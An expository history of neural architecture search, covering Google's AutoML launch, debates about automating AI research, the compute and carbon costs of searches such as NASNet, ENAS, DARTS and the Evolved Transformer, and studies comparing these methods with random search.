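Google turned the idea into a product on 17 January 2018. The first version, AutoML Vision, let a business train an image classifier by uploading pictures through a drag-and-drop page. Google's launch announcement, *Cloud AutoML*, said a simple model would take minutes and a production-ready one as little as a day. It also said that businesses with limited expertise would be able to build custom models and that experts would become "even more productive". Vanian (2018), reporting on the launch, noted that Google faced intense competition from Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

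Early users wanted Google's service for ordinary image classification tasks with unusual categories. Urban Outfitters was evaluating it for labelling clothes by pattern and neckline, Disney was labelling merchandise by character, and the Zoological Society of London wanted to identify the animals in millions of camera-trap photographs. Google reported that the service made fewer errors on public datasets than generic image-recognition services did, but its announcement gave no comparison with a model built by an expert.

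The product combined architecture search with transfer learning, which takes a network already trained on a large dataset and adjusts its weights to fit a smaller one. Google did not say how much each contributed. The product could hardly have trained thousands of candidate networks in a few minutes, so transfer learning probably contributed more to the fastest models.

### Would researchers still be needed?

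Le and Zoph laughed when a reporter asked whether they were on track to put themselves out of a job, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In their announcement, they said they hoped to inspire new types of network and to let non-experts create networks for their needs. Pichai told the magazine that the work could "accelerate the whole field", a claim that does not imply replacing researchers.

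Dean came closer. After the 2017 talk, someone asked whether the method would be a tool for people or the way all networks would be built. "Could be both," Dean answered, and added that the system could run 12,000 experiments in a weekend, which humans were not good at. But Dean also described how people could learn from the results. Google had run a similar search for the rule that updates a network's weights during training, and many of the best rules contained the factor

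$$e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}$$

where $g$ is the current gradient for a weight and $m$ is a running average of recent ones. If the two have the same sign, the factor is about 2.7 and the weight moves faster. If they differ, it is about 0.37 and the weight slows down. Dean thought this made good intuitive sense. A researcher could take the idea and use it elsewhere.

Researchers outside Google were also cautious. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had explored similar ideas in the 1990s, called the results exciting but said in January 2017 that the approach needed too much computing power to replace experts even partially. Otkrist Gupta, who worked on the MIT search, wanted to free data scientists to work on "higher-level ideas".

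Some of the press went much further. The Next Web's *Google’s AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) announced that "the robot student has become the self-replicating master". The search picked from options that its designers had listed, and it did not copy itself or write its own code. Other outlets were more careful. Futurism's *Google's AutoML* described AI that could supplement human efforts, and Tom's Hardware's *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)* explained that Google wanted to lower the barrier to entry for companies.

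The *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz asked Renato Negrinho, who built architecture search tools at Carnegie Mellon University, about Google's long-term hope of relieving the shortage of AI researchers. Dean had spoken of the experts that companies lacked, and the question shows how easily people confused that shortage with a shortage of researchers. In *New York Times chat about architecture search and meta-learning*, Negrinho (2019) replied that the technique would not replace researchers. He expected it to give them better tools and shift their work to problems that a search could not easily address.

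### Why the hope was reasonable

Expertise was scarce. Dean guessed in 2017 that ten million organisations should be using machine learning and that about a thousand had hired experts. In 2018 the guess was that 10,000 of the ten million had models in use. The figures are rough, but even the higher one means that only one organisation in a thousand was using machine learning in its products.

Designing networks by hand was also slow. Le and Zoph gave the example of GoogLeNet, an image network that had taken years of careful experiments. Each experiment could last days, and people then had to study the results before planning the next batch. Dean thought keeping track of 50 or 100 experiments was already hard for a person, while a search could use each result automatically.

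In his 1990 undergraduate thesis, Dean trained neural networks on many processors at once and thought that a 64-processor machine would make them work much better. The networks needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, which they had by 2017. Google had just built a system of 256 custom chips that could perform 11.5 million billion operations per second, and it planned to install many of these systems.

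The strongest precedent for automating architecture design was that learned features had replaced hand-made ones. Hu (2018) pointed out in *Understanding AutoML and Neural Architecture Search* that researchers had spent decades devising ways to summarise pictures, such as colour histograms, before networks learned to work directly from pixels. Accuracy in the ImageNet competition then rose by about ten percentage points in 2012. Google's translation system had changed in a similar way. According to Dean, the old version needed 500,000 lines of code, while the neural version needed 500 lines in Google's TensorFlow software and translated much better.

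This precedent has two weaknesses. Networks learn features through gradient-based training, which gives far more guidance than the single score most architecture searches got from each candidate. Learned features also had not made experts less necessary, and in 2017 companies were paying a premium for them. If automating architecture design had the same effect, more organisations would use machine learning and might want more experts.

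### Architecture search as a step towards self-improving AI

Some writers, including Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, saw the beginning of something larger. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) began with what he called the manual approach to general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as humans. Researchers invent one building block at a time, such as convolution or attention, and someone eventually combines them. Clune listed dozens of blocks and doubted that people could easily put them together. A block that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts would be very hard to debug. The work might also need a single large team for years or decades, while science usually rewards small teams that publish several papers a year.

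Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn to produce general AI from a simple start. It would have to learn the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the system trains. Architecture search was early work on learning the architecture. Clune expected the AI-generating approach to succeed because learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, and because such an algorithm could easily use more computation. Darwinian evolution also showed that a simple process can produce intelligence, although it needed an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knew how to reproduce its success with much less. Clune thought this approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty". He considered the environments the hardest part, and there was very little research on them.

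Clune cited AmoebaNet's records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as evidence of the trend, although people had decided much of that network's design and size. Negrinho, who also believed search might eventually outperform experts, wrote that this "does not imply super-intelligence", only better models for tasks such as speech recognition and translation.

A system can improve itself repeatedly only if each improvement makes it better at finding the next. These searches did not work that way, because Zoph and Le's controller designed image classifiers, and a better image classifier cannot design networks. *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023) describes AutoML as a single step of improvement, partly because the search algorithm is usually separate from the system it optimizes. Progress levels off after that step. People can start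 another round by building a better search, so the process is recursive only in a looser sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts NAS and automated hyperparameter tuning among the weak loops of recursive improvement that already exist but do not run on their own. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also includes NAS in its history of self-improvement.

### Thomas's objections

In July 2018, Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning to people from other fields, questioned whether architecture was the main obstacle in most projects. Thomas listed more than 30 steps in a machine learning practitioner's work, including finding out what data an organisation has, checking which of it will be available when the model is in use, and monitoring the finished model for changes in its inputs. Choosing an architecture is one of these steps, and Thomas thought it was rarely the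 hardest or slowest. Two of the most time-consuming and frustrating were cleaning data and getting a deep network to train at all. These are hard to separate, because training problems often send the practitioner back to the data. Charles Sutton gave a similar account in *Towards Semi-Automated Machine Learning* (2019), which lists data preparation, data cleaning and debugging among the tasks that dominate practical work.

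Thomas also doubted that most users needed a new architecture. There was no evidence that each dataset had its own best one, and Google had found NASNet's cells on CIFAR-10 and reused them on ImageNet. A few researchers could run searches and publish the results, and everyone else could adapt the published networks by transfer learning. Thomas argued that nobody could use search and transfer learning on the same problem, since a new architecture has no trained weights to adapt. In the Synced interview, Le described combining them by searching on the user's own data, training the resulting architecture on ImageNet, and then adjusting its weights to the user's data. But this requires both a search and a long training run. Le also predicted that searching directly on each dataset, without transfer learning, would give better networks within a few years. He said Google's research already supported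 this, but gave no figures.

These objections are strongest against the idea that hundreds of thousands of developers needed to design networks. They apply less to researchers whose job is to find new architectures, and Thomas agreed that search was useful for that work.

As an alternative, Thomas proposed "augmented" machine learning, in which software helps people decide. The main example was Leslie Smith's learning rate finder, which trains a network briefly while steadily raising the learning rate and plots the error so a person can choose a good rate from the chart. Thomas said this was faster than automatic tuning and taught the user something about training. Better methods can also remove the need for tuning. For example, batch normalization, which rescales the values passing through a network, had made training faster for everyone without a huge search.

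A year later, Thomas (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, told an AutoML workshop that fast.ai had reached that many people without methods from the AutoML literature. This shows that there was another way to spread expertise, though the number does not measure how good their models were. Fast.ai had an interest in teaching, and Thomas had also pointed out that Google had a financial interest in promoting computing power, which it had more of than almost anyone.

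In December 2018, Li and Talwalkar concluded in *What is neural architecture search?* that the methods were not ready for wide use. On CIFAR-10, a well-tuned human design had an error of 2.31%. DARTS, a search method that took about one GPU-day, reached 2.83% with about an eighth as many weights. AmoebaNet reached 2.13%, but its search took more than 1,000 GPU-days. On Penn Treebank, the best human design had a perplexity of 54.4 and the best searched one 55.7. Li and Talwalkar thought that search might eventually surpass human designers, but until then they advised practitioners to take an existing human design and use their computing power to tune its hyperparameters automatically.

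## What the searches cost and how the cost was cut, 2017 to 2021

Teams at Google released two cell searches in February 2018. The evolutionary search behind AmoebaNet used more computation than any other well-known cell search, running on 450 graphics processors for a week. ENAS, which used among the least, ran on one graphics processor for about half a day, and its network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was only 0.2 percentage points higher than AmoebaNet's.

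### Training every candidate

Dividing a search's GPU-days by the number of candidates gives the average time spent on each.

| Search | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | Networks trained | GPU-hours per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 21–28 | 16,800–22,400 | 12,800 | 32–42 |
| NASNet | 450–500 | 3–4 | 1,350–2,000 | 20,000 | 1.6–2.4 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 | 7 | 3,150 | 20,000 | 3.8 |

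The ranges come from conflicting reports. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) lists 21 to 28 days for the first search, while *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, the 2017 NASNet paper, gives 28. Zoph and Le co-wrote both papers. Some later surveys put the first search at two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days. For NASNet's own search, the main text of the 2017 paper describes 500 GPUs running for four days, but the appendix describes a pool of 450, so some later papers count 2,000 GPU-days and others 1,800 or fewer. A footnote in the NASNet paper also mislabels 22,400 and 2,000 GPU-days as GPU-hours. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) does the same with AmoebaNet's 3,150, which understates that search's compute by a factor of 24.

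The amount of computation in a GPU-day also depends on the GPU. NASNet's search took fewer GPU-days than Zoph and Le's earlier search partly because it ran on P100 processors, which were faster than the K40s they had used. The NASNet team also trained each candidate for 20 epochs instead of 50 and kept the candidates small.

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) lists cloud prices for a P100 GPU from $0.43 an hour, if the provider may interrupt the work, to $1.46 on demand. At those prices, 2,000 GPU-days cost roughly $21,000 to $70,000, and 22,400 GPU-days cost roughly $230,000 to $785,000, though the second range is probably too high for Zoph and Le's older processors. Owning the hardware required more money up front. At the paper's price of about $20,000 for a server with eight GPUs, a university would have needed over a million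 dollars to buy 450 GPUs.

These searches took a lot of computation because they trained thousands of networks and got very little information from each one. Pham and colleagues identified the bottleneck as training each candidate to convergence, measuring its accuracy and throwing away its weights. Every candidate had to learn to recognise the same edges and textures from scratch. NASNet's search made 400,000 passes through the training data to give its controller 20,000 accuracy figures. Shorter training and smaller networks made each figure quicker to produce, but each one still took hours of computation.

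### ENAS: one set of weights for all candidates

Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), developed by Pham and colleagues, reuses weights across candidate architectures by treating each candidate as a set of paths through one large network. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), ENAS was the first NAS method to propose weight sharing explicitly.

The recurrent cell for Penn Treebank shows how this works. The cell has 12 nodes, and for each node after the first the controller picks one earlier node as input and one of four functions. Each pair of nodes has its own weight matrix. If node 4 takes its input from node 1 and applies tanh, it computes

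$$h_4 = \tanh(h_1 W_{4,1})$$

Any other cell in which node 4 takes its input from node 1 uses the same matrix $W_{4,1}$, even if it applies a different function. Twelve nodes form 66 pairs, so 66 matrices are enough for about $10^{15}$ possible cells. The real system had about twice as many matrices because Pham and colleagues added a gate to each connection. In the image networks, each operation at each position has its own weights, which are shared by all candidates that use that operation at that position.

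The search on CIFAR-10 alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller:

1. The controller generates an architecture, and the software trains only the weights on that architecture's paths, using one small batch of pictures. It continues with newly generated architectures for a full pass through the training set.
2. The software holds the shared weights fixed and trains the controller with REINFORCE. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on one small batch of validation pictures.
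3. After 310 epochs of this, the controller generates several architectures. The software scores each on one batch, keeps the best, discards the shared weights and trains that architecture from scratch.

Scoring a candidate therefore means running it on a batch of pictures without training it separately. The whole search takes 310 passes through the data, about 1,300 times fewer than NASNet's. This roughly matches the reduction of more than 1,000 times that Pham and colleagues reported.

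With cutout, the ENAS network had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size. Pham and colleagues suspected that NASNet did better only because its team had trained many finalists and picked the best. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and DeepMind later ran ENAS eight times, trained each resulting cell briefly, and chose the best, but they still got 2.91%, which gives this explanation little support. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing weights also keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance, so the scores may rank candidates wrongly.

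### DARTS: searching by gradient

ENAS still needed a controller that learned by trial and error. The Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind researchers, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed it. Gradient-based training cannot make a discrete choice, such as the one between a convolution and a pooling layer, so DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) applies all the options at once and adjusts how much each contributes. For the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ in a cell, it computes

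$$m(x) = p_1\, o_1(x) + \cdots + p_K\, o_K(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \cdots + e^{\alpha_K}}$$

Here $x$ is the output of node $i$, $o_1$ to $o_K$ are the possible operations, and $m(x)$ is their mixture. Each connection has its own adjustable number $\alpha_k$ for each operation. The fraction is a softmax, which turns these numbers into positive shares $p_k$ that add up to one. With three operations and all $\alpha$ at zero, each contributes a third. If training moves them to 2, 1 and 0, the shares become about 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in $\alpha$ now produces a small change in the network's error, so gradient-based training works.

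In the image search, each connection has eight options, including no connection. A cell has 14 connections, and there are two types of cell, so 224 numbers describe the mixture. Liu and colleagues estimate that the mixture can turn into about $10^{18}$ different architectures. Each gradient shows how to adjust all 224 numbers, whereas a reward in the earlier searches was a single score for a whole architecture.

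DARTS solves the nested problem only approximately. Ideally, it would retrain the weights $w$ in full after every change to $\alpha$. Instead, it repeats two short steps:

1. Adjust $\alpha$ to reduce the validation loss, following $\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big)$.
2. Adjust $w$ to reduce the training loss, following $\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$.

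The expression $w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$ approximates the fully trained weights by the weights after one more training step of size $\xi$. In Shukla and colleagues' analogy for nested problems, the manufacturer anticipates only the retailer's next small adjustment, not the final order. Setting $\xi$ to zero leaves out even that adjustment. This makes the search faster but gave worse results in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

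Liu and colleagues also tried merging the two levels by fitting $\alpha$ and $w$ to all the data together. The error rose from 2.76% to 3.56% in one version and to 4.16% in another. They suspected that the architecture had overfitted the training data, which separate validation data should prevent.

When the search ends, the software keeps the two strongest incoming connections for each node, with the strongest operation on each, and deletes the rest. It then trains the resulting network from scratch. This final network differs from the mixture that the search optimized, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged. It is also larger, with a stack of 20 cells. The search used eight because running every operation at once takes a lot of memory, and the search had to fit on one GPU.

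The table shows how much compute each search used, as Liu and colleagues list it, and the error rates of networks trained with cutout. AmoebaNet-B is another network from the AmoebaNet project.

| Search | GPU-days | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, $\xi = 0$ | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.00% |
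| DARTS, $\xi > 0$ | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76% |

When Liu and colleagues trained the NASNet-A cell with their own code, its error was 2.83%, slightly higher than the DARTS cell's. On this benchmark, DARTS's search of 4 GPU-days had found a cell about as good as the one from NASNet's search of 2,000. In 2019, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reported a search that took 0.17 GPU-days, about 10,000 times less than NASNet's, though on a newer processor, the V100.

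### Costs missing from the published figures

The 4 GPU-days cover four search runs of about a day each. The single GPU-day that Li and Talwalkar quoted in 2018 matches one run. Liu and colleagues spent another GPU-day choosing among the four cells. They then trained the chosen network ten times to report an average, and each training run took 1.5 GPU-days, so the published result required about 20 GPU-days in all. Training the ImageNet version took 12 days on one GPU, three times as long as the four search runs combined.

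The reported figures for the larger searches left out more computation. AmoebaNet's 3,150 GPU-days cover only one of the 15 runs in the comparison by Real and colleagues, which together took about 47,000 GPU-days. Much of that time went to testing the other methods, but AmoebaNet-A was the evolved architecture with the highest validation accuracy, so finding it apparently took all five evolution runs, or 15,750 GPU-days. Before these runs, the team had tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for the controller.

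NASNet-A, B and C came from the best three of an unstated number of searches. Fully training the 250 shortlisted networks would add 375 GPU-days if each took 1.5 GPU-days, as a network of similar size did for Liu and colleagues. The NASNet team had also run smaller experiments to find a good search space.

Designing networks by hand uses a lot of computation too. In their tables, Pham and colleagues and Liu and colleagues put a dash where the computation for human designs would go, because nobody had recorded it. Strubell and colleagues had records for one of their own projects, a language-processing model that won a best-paper award in 2018. Over 172 days, they ran 123 small grid searches with 4,789 training jobs, using 9,998 GPU-days. That is about five times the 2,000 GPU-days usually given for NASNet, and at cloud prices it would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. One project cannot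 show what is typical, but compared with this one, NASNet's search looks less extravagant than it does in those tables.

### The "five cars" estimate

Strubell and colleagues became much better known for their estimate of the emissions from Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer architecture on which modern language models are based. They wanted to draw attention to the energy used in language research, and this search was their most striking example. They estimated that it had emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

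Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. The large version of the Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, so Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would have taken 274,120 hours on the same machine. They multiplied this by the machine's power draw of 1,515 watts and by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads, which gave about 656,000 kilowatt-hours. At the average emissions rate for American electricity, that meant 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 284 tonnes, compared with 126,000 pounds for a car over its lifetime, including fuel.

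Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The team included all the researchers who had run the search, so it had an interest in a low figure but also had the actual measurements. The search had used a proxy task, which scored candidates on a smaller model with smaller batches of text, and only the best candidates were scaled up to full size. The table shows each step of the correction.

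| Assumption changed | Reduction | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 |
| Small Transformer instead of the large one | 2.3 times | 122 |
| Batches one-eighth the size | 8 times | 15.2 |
| Google's TPU chips instead of P100s | 3.3 times | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre instead of an average one | 1.4 times | 3.2 |

Only the reductions for the proxy task, which multiply to 18.7, correct a mistake. Strubell and colleagues deliberately assumed common hardware in an average data centre, and under that assumption the corrected estimate is 15.2 tonnes, about a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions. The remaining factor of nearly five reflects Google's better equipment, so it applies to what this search emitted but not to what the same search would emit elsewhere.

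There was evidence of the mistake in Strubell and colleagues' own cost table, which listed the search twice. They estimated that it would take 32,623 hours and cost between $44,000 and $147,000 on Google's chips, but would cost between $943,000 and $3.2 million on P100s. The estimate for Google's chips used the small Transformer, and the P100 estimate used the large one. Google later counted 32,633 chip-hours, nearly the same number as in the table. Strubell and colleagues had left the emissions for Google's chips blank because Google had not published the chips' power consumption. Patterson and colleagues agreed that the original description of the search had scattered the necessary details over several subsections, and recommended that researchers report energy use themselves.

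By then the comparison had spread widely. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, traced it to a tweet that showed the table of estimates. News outlets repeated it, and many readers took "five cars" as the footprint of training any AI model, although the same 2019 paper had estimated 26 pounds for training a small Transformer. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use collected for the 2025 paper in April of that year, nine still repeated the comparison. *Misinformation by Omission* itself gives the figure of 284 tonnes without Google's correction.

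### Does a search pay for itself?

Patterson and colleagues also argued that dividing emissions by the number of searches is the wrong measure, because researchers run a search once and reuse the result. They compared a search to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient light bulb. Nobody would add the simulation's emissions to those of every bulb, and the savings from all the bulbs could easily exceed them.

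In terms of energy, a search that uses $S$ pays for itself after $n$ training runs if

$$n\,(E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}) > S$$

where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the energy needed to train the old and new designs to the same accuracy. The Evolved Transformer search used 7.5 megawatt-hours. On Google's chips, training the large Transformer for translation took 40 kilowatt-hours, and an Evolved Transformer of the same accuracy took 30. Each run therefore saved 10 kilowatt-hours, and the search would break even after about 750 runs.

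Using the Evolved Transformer in one much larger model saved more emissions than the search had produced. Google used it in Meena, a chatbot whose training took 232 megawatt-hours and emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimated that the ordinary Transformer would have added 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the emissions of the search. This estimate may be too high, since it implies that the ordinary Transformer needs 50% more energy, while the translation measurements suggest about 33%. Even at 33%, the Evolved Transformer saved about 32 tonnes, ten times what the search emitted.

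Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, generalised this into a rule that a search is a net gain if people train the resulting model "more than a few times". That is true for models of Meena's size, where one run is enough, but not for models of the size used in the translation experiments. The calculation leaves out searches that produced nothing useful, and it compares the new design with the original Transformer rather than with what people might have designed by hand in the meantime. But it also leaves out the savings from using the finished model. Nvidia estimated that running trained models accounts for 80% to 90% of machine learning computation, so a design that also takes less computation to run could offset its search much sooner. In every case the benefit depends on other people adopting the design,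 and how little computation the search took does not show how useful the Evolved Transformer proved to be.

### Next to a training run in 2025

The searches that seemed extravagant in 2017 used little energy compared with training a recent large language model. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025, about 470 times the energy of the Evolved Transformer search. Training Meta's earlier Llama 3 family emitted 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 40 times even the mistaken "five cars" estimate.

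Zoph and Le's search was much larger than the one for the Evolved Transformer, but nobody seems to have measured its energy use. If their processors drew about as much power as the P100s that Google measured later, the search's 22,400 GPU-days would have used 160 to 230 megawatt-hours, depending on the data centre. Training Llama 4 Scout would still have used at least 15 times as much. The gap is probably larger for the biggest proprietary models, but by early 2025 the developers of most notable models had stopped releasing the information needed to calculate it.

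Training one large language model now takes too much energy for the original method to be practical. Training 12,800 candidates the size of Llama 4 Scout would take about 45 million megawatt-hours, nearly three times the electricity that all of Google used in 2020. A search for a large language model's architecture therefore has to score nearly all its candidates with small proxies, shared weights or some other shortcut, and the accuracy of those scores limits how good an architecture it can find.

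## Tests against random search, 2019 to 2020

A search strategy is worth its complexity only if it finds better networks than random search does with the same amount of computation. Most early papers did not test this well. Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on Penn Treebank. After every 400 networks, they compared the two methods' best networks and the averages of their best few, and the controller was ahead on both. They published no such comparison for CIFAR-10.

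The comparisons with random search were weaker for the methods that needed less compute. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with one random architecture. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 8 random architectures on text and the best of 24 on images. The chance that at least one of $n$ random draws lands in the top fraction $q$ of a search space is $1-(1-q)^n$. For the top 5%, that chance is 5% with one draw, 34% with 8 and 71% with 24. The draws were few because each network took a lot of compute to train. Liu and colleagues used half a GPU-day to train each random text network and four GPU-hours for each image network.

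### Random search on the same budget as DARTS

In 2019, Li and Talwalkar ran random search on the same search spaces as DARTS, with about as much computation. One of the two versions they tested, ASHA, draws candidates at random and stops training the weak ones early. It evaluated more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

The other version combined random search with weight sharing and amounts to ENAS without the controller:

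1. For each small batch of training data, the software draws a random architecture and trains only the shared weights on its paths.
2. It then uses the shared weights to score thousands of new random architectures (2,000 for text and 5,000 for images) and keeps the best.
3. It repeats the process with four random seeds, trains the four winners from scratch and picks the best of them for the final, longer training.

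The GPU-days in the results table cover the search and the choice of a finalist. For CIFAR-10, most error rates are averages over ten trainings of the same architecture, but the one for ENAS is a single result.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | – | 2.89% | – |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 | 2.76% | 5 |
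| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search by Liu and colleagues (8 or 24 draws) | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search with ASHA | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85% | 9.7 |

On text, random search with weight sharing beat DARTS by 0.2 points of perplexity and set a record for architecture search. On images, its error was 0.09 percentage points higher than that of DARTS. ASHA did less well, but still far better than the random baseline published by Liu and colleagues. Li and Talwalkar wrote that ASHA did at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. That is generous to ASHA, because its perplexity was 0.1 worse than the published figure for ENAS, and on images they compared the best of its ten training runs, with 2.85% error, to the ENAS result.

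Random search also needed some human help. With the settings that DARTS used for training the shared weights, the four image winners had an average error of 3.45%. Li and Talwalkar tried four more combinations of settings before they lowered the average to 3.03% and found the cell in the table. They chose between the winners by their error on the test images, so the final figures for their random search and their rerun of DARTS are probably a little optimistic. But they trained the final networks with settings that Liu and colleagues had tuned for the DARTS cell, which may have disadvantaged random search.

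Li and Talwalkar could not fully reproduce the good results when they repeated the search with new seeds. On text, the second run reached 56.5 instead of 55.5, which is worse than DARTS and about level with ASHA. On images, six runs gave errors of 2.85%, 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%. They average 2.92%, and the table shows the best of the six. DARTS therefore kept a small lead on images, while the text results varied more between two runs of the same method than between methods.

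Much of this variation came from how the final cell was chosen. Liu and colleagues had trained their four candidate cells for 100 epochs and kept the most accurate. Li and Talwalkar trained the four cells from their rerun of DARTS for 100 epochs, then continued to 600. The cell that ranked first at 100 epochs had fallen to last by 600, and the third-ranked cell had risen to first.

Li and Talwalkar also list Penn Treebank results for an older human design, the plain LSTM. With hand-chosen settings, it reached a perplexity of 57.3. Tuning its hyperparameters with ASHA took 13 GPU-days and lowered the perplexity to 56.3, the same as the published result for ENAS.

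### Twelve papers without random seeds

Li and Talwalkar also checked whether other researchers could reproduce the results of 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at three leading machine learning conferences since 2018. To repeat a result exactly, a reader needs the code for the search, the code for training the final network, an account of any tuning done afterwards, and the random seeds. Six papers came with search code, seven came with code for the final training, and five came with neither. None came with the seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the results exactly.

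A missing seed matters because the reported result is the best network the search found, and the best of many noisy results varies a lot from run to run. Only two of the 12 papers, including the DARTS paper, reported more than one search, so readers of the other ten could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from luck.

Li and Talwalkar called a result broadly reproducible if an independent run with other seeds gave similar results. DARTS passed this test. The text result for ENAS failed an easier test, in which Li and Talwalkar trained the published architecture with the published code and could not reach the reported perplexity of 56.3. Liu and colleagues had got 58.6 with their own code. The ENAS team later released new code and reported that it reproduced the result, but Li and Talwalkar had not checked it.

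The cost of searching explains some of these failings. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars, even though they covered only methods that were cheap by the standards of the time.

### Ten searches against ten random draws

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, mostly at EPFL, a Swiss university, used a simpler baseline in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They drew ten architectures at random, trained each one fully and averaged the results. They also ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each with different seeds, and trained the resulting architectures in the same way. NAO is a search method that trains a network to predict accuracy and then moves towards designs with higher predicted accuracy.

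| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | p-value | Penn Treebank validation perplexity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 96.44 ± 0.19 | – | 60.13 ± 0.65 | – |
| DARTS | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 0.20 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 |
| ENAS | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 0.01 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 |
| NAO | 96.86 ± 0.17 | <0.01 | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation over the ten runs. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method were no different from random draws. On text, ENAS and DARTS were indistinguishable from random draws, NAO was worse, and the best text cell in the experiment was one of the random ones.

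Yu and colleagues concluded that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling. Their own p-values contradict this for images, where ENAS and NAO were clearly better. But their advantages were only 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points, which is little for a search over up to $10^{18}$ architectures.

The gains might be this small because the search space contained nothing much better than the average architecture, or because the methods failed to find better ones that existed. To tell which, Yu and colleagues turned to smaller spaces in which they knew how good every architecture was.

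The text experiment used a cell cut to two nodes, which left 32 possible cells. Training all 32 ten times each took about 5,000 GPU-hours. No search method found the best cell in any of its ten runs, and DARTS never found one of the top five. ENAS settled on the same cell every time, and that cell's perplexity of 69.99 was slightly worse than the average of 69.69 for all 32.

The image tests used a public table of results for 423,624 small networks that Google had just released. The best architecture from ten runs of ENAS ranked 96,939th, in the top 23%. The chance that it would beat all of ten networks drawn at random is $(1-0.229)^{10}$, or about 7%. The corresponding chance was 24% for DARTS and 62% for NAO. Even NAO's result was due to luck, because the architecture it returned was always one from the random set it had started with.

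### Shared weights put candidates in the wrong order

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing. A search that scores candidates with shared weights can pick good ones only if the scores put them in roughly the order they would have after separate training. To measure this agreement, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of architectures that are in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have about 0. If there are no ties, the ranking from shared weights has a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the correct order.

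They trained the shared weights on a new random architecture for each batch, much as Li and Talwalkar had, and repeated this ten times. In the space of 32 text cells, the average tau was −0.004, so the scores were no better than chance at predicting which of two cells was better. In one typical run, the sixth-best cell ranked first. For images, tau was 0.441 in the smallest space, so about 72% of pairs were in the right order. Tau fell as the space grew and more architectures shared each weight. In the full space of 423,624 networks, it was 0.195, or 60% of pairs in the right order.

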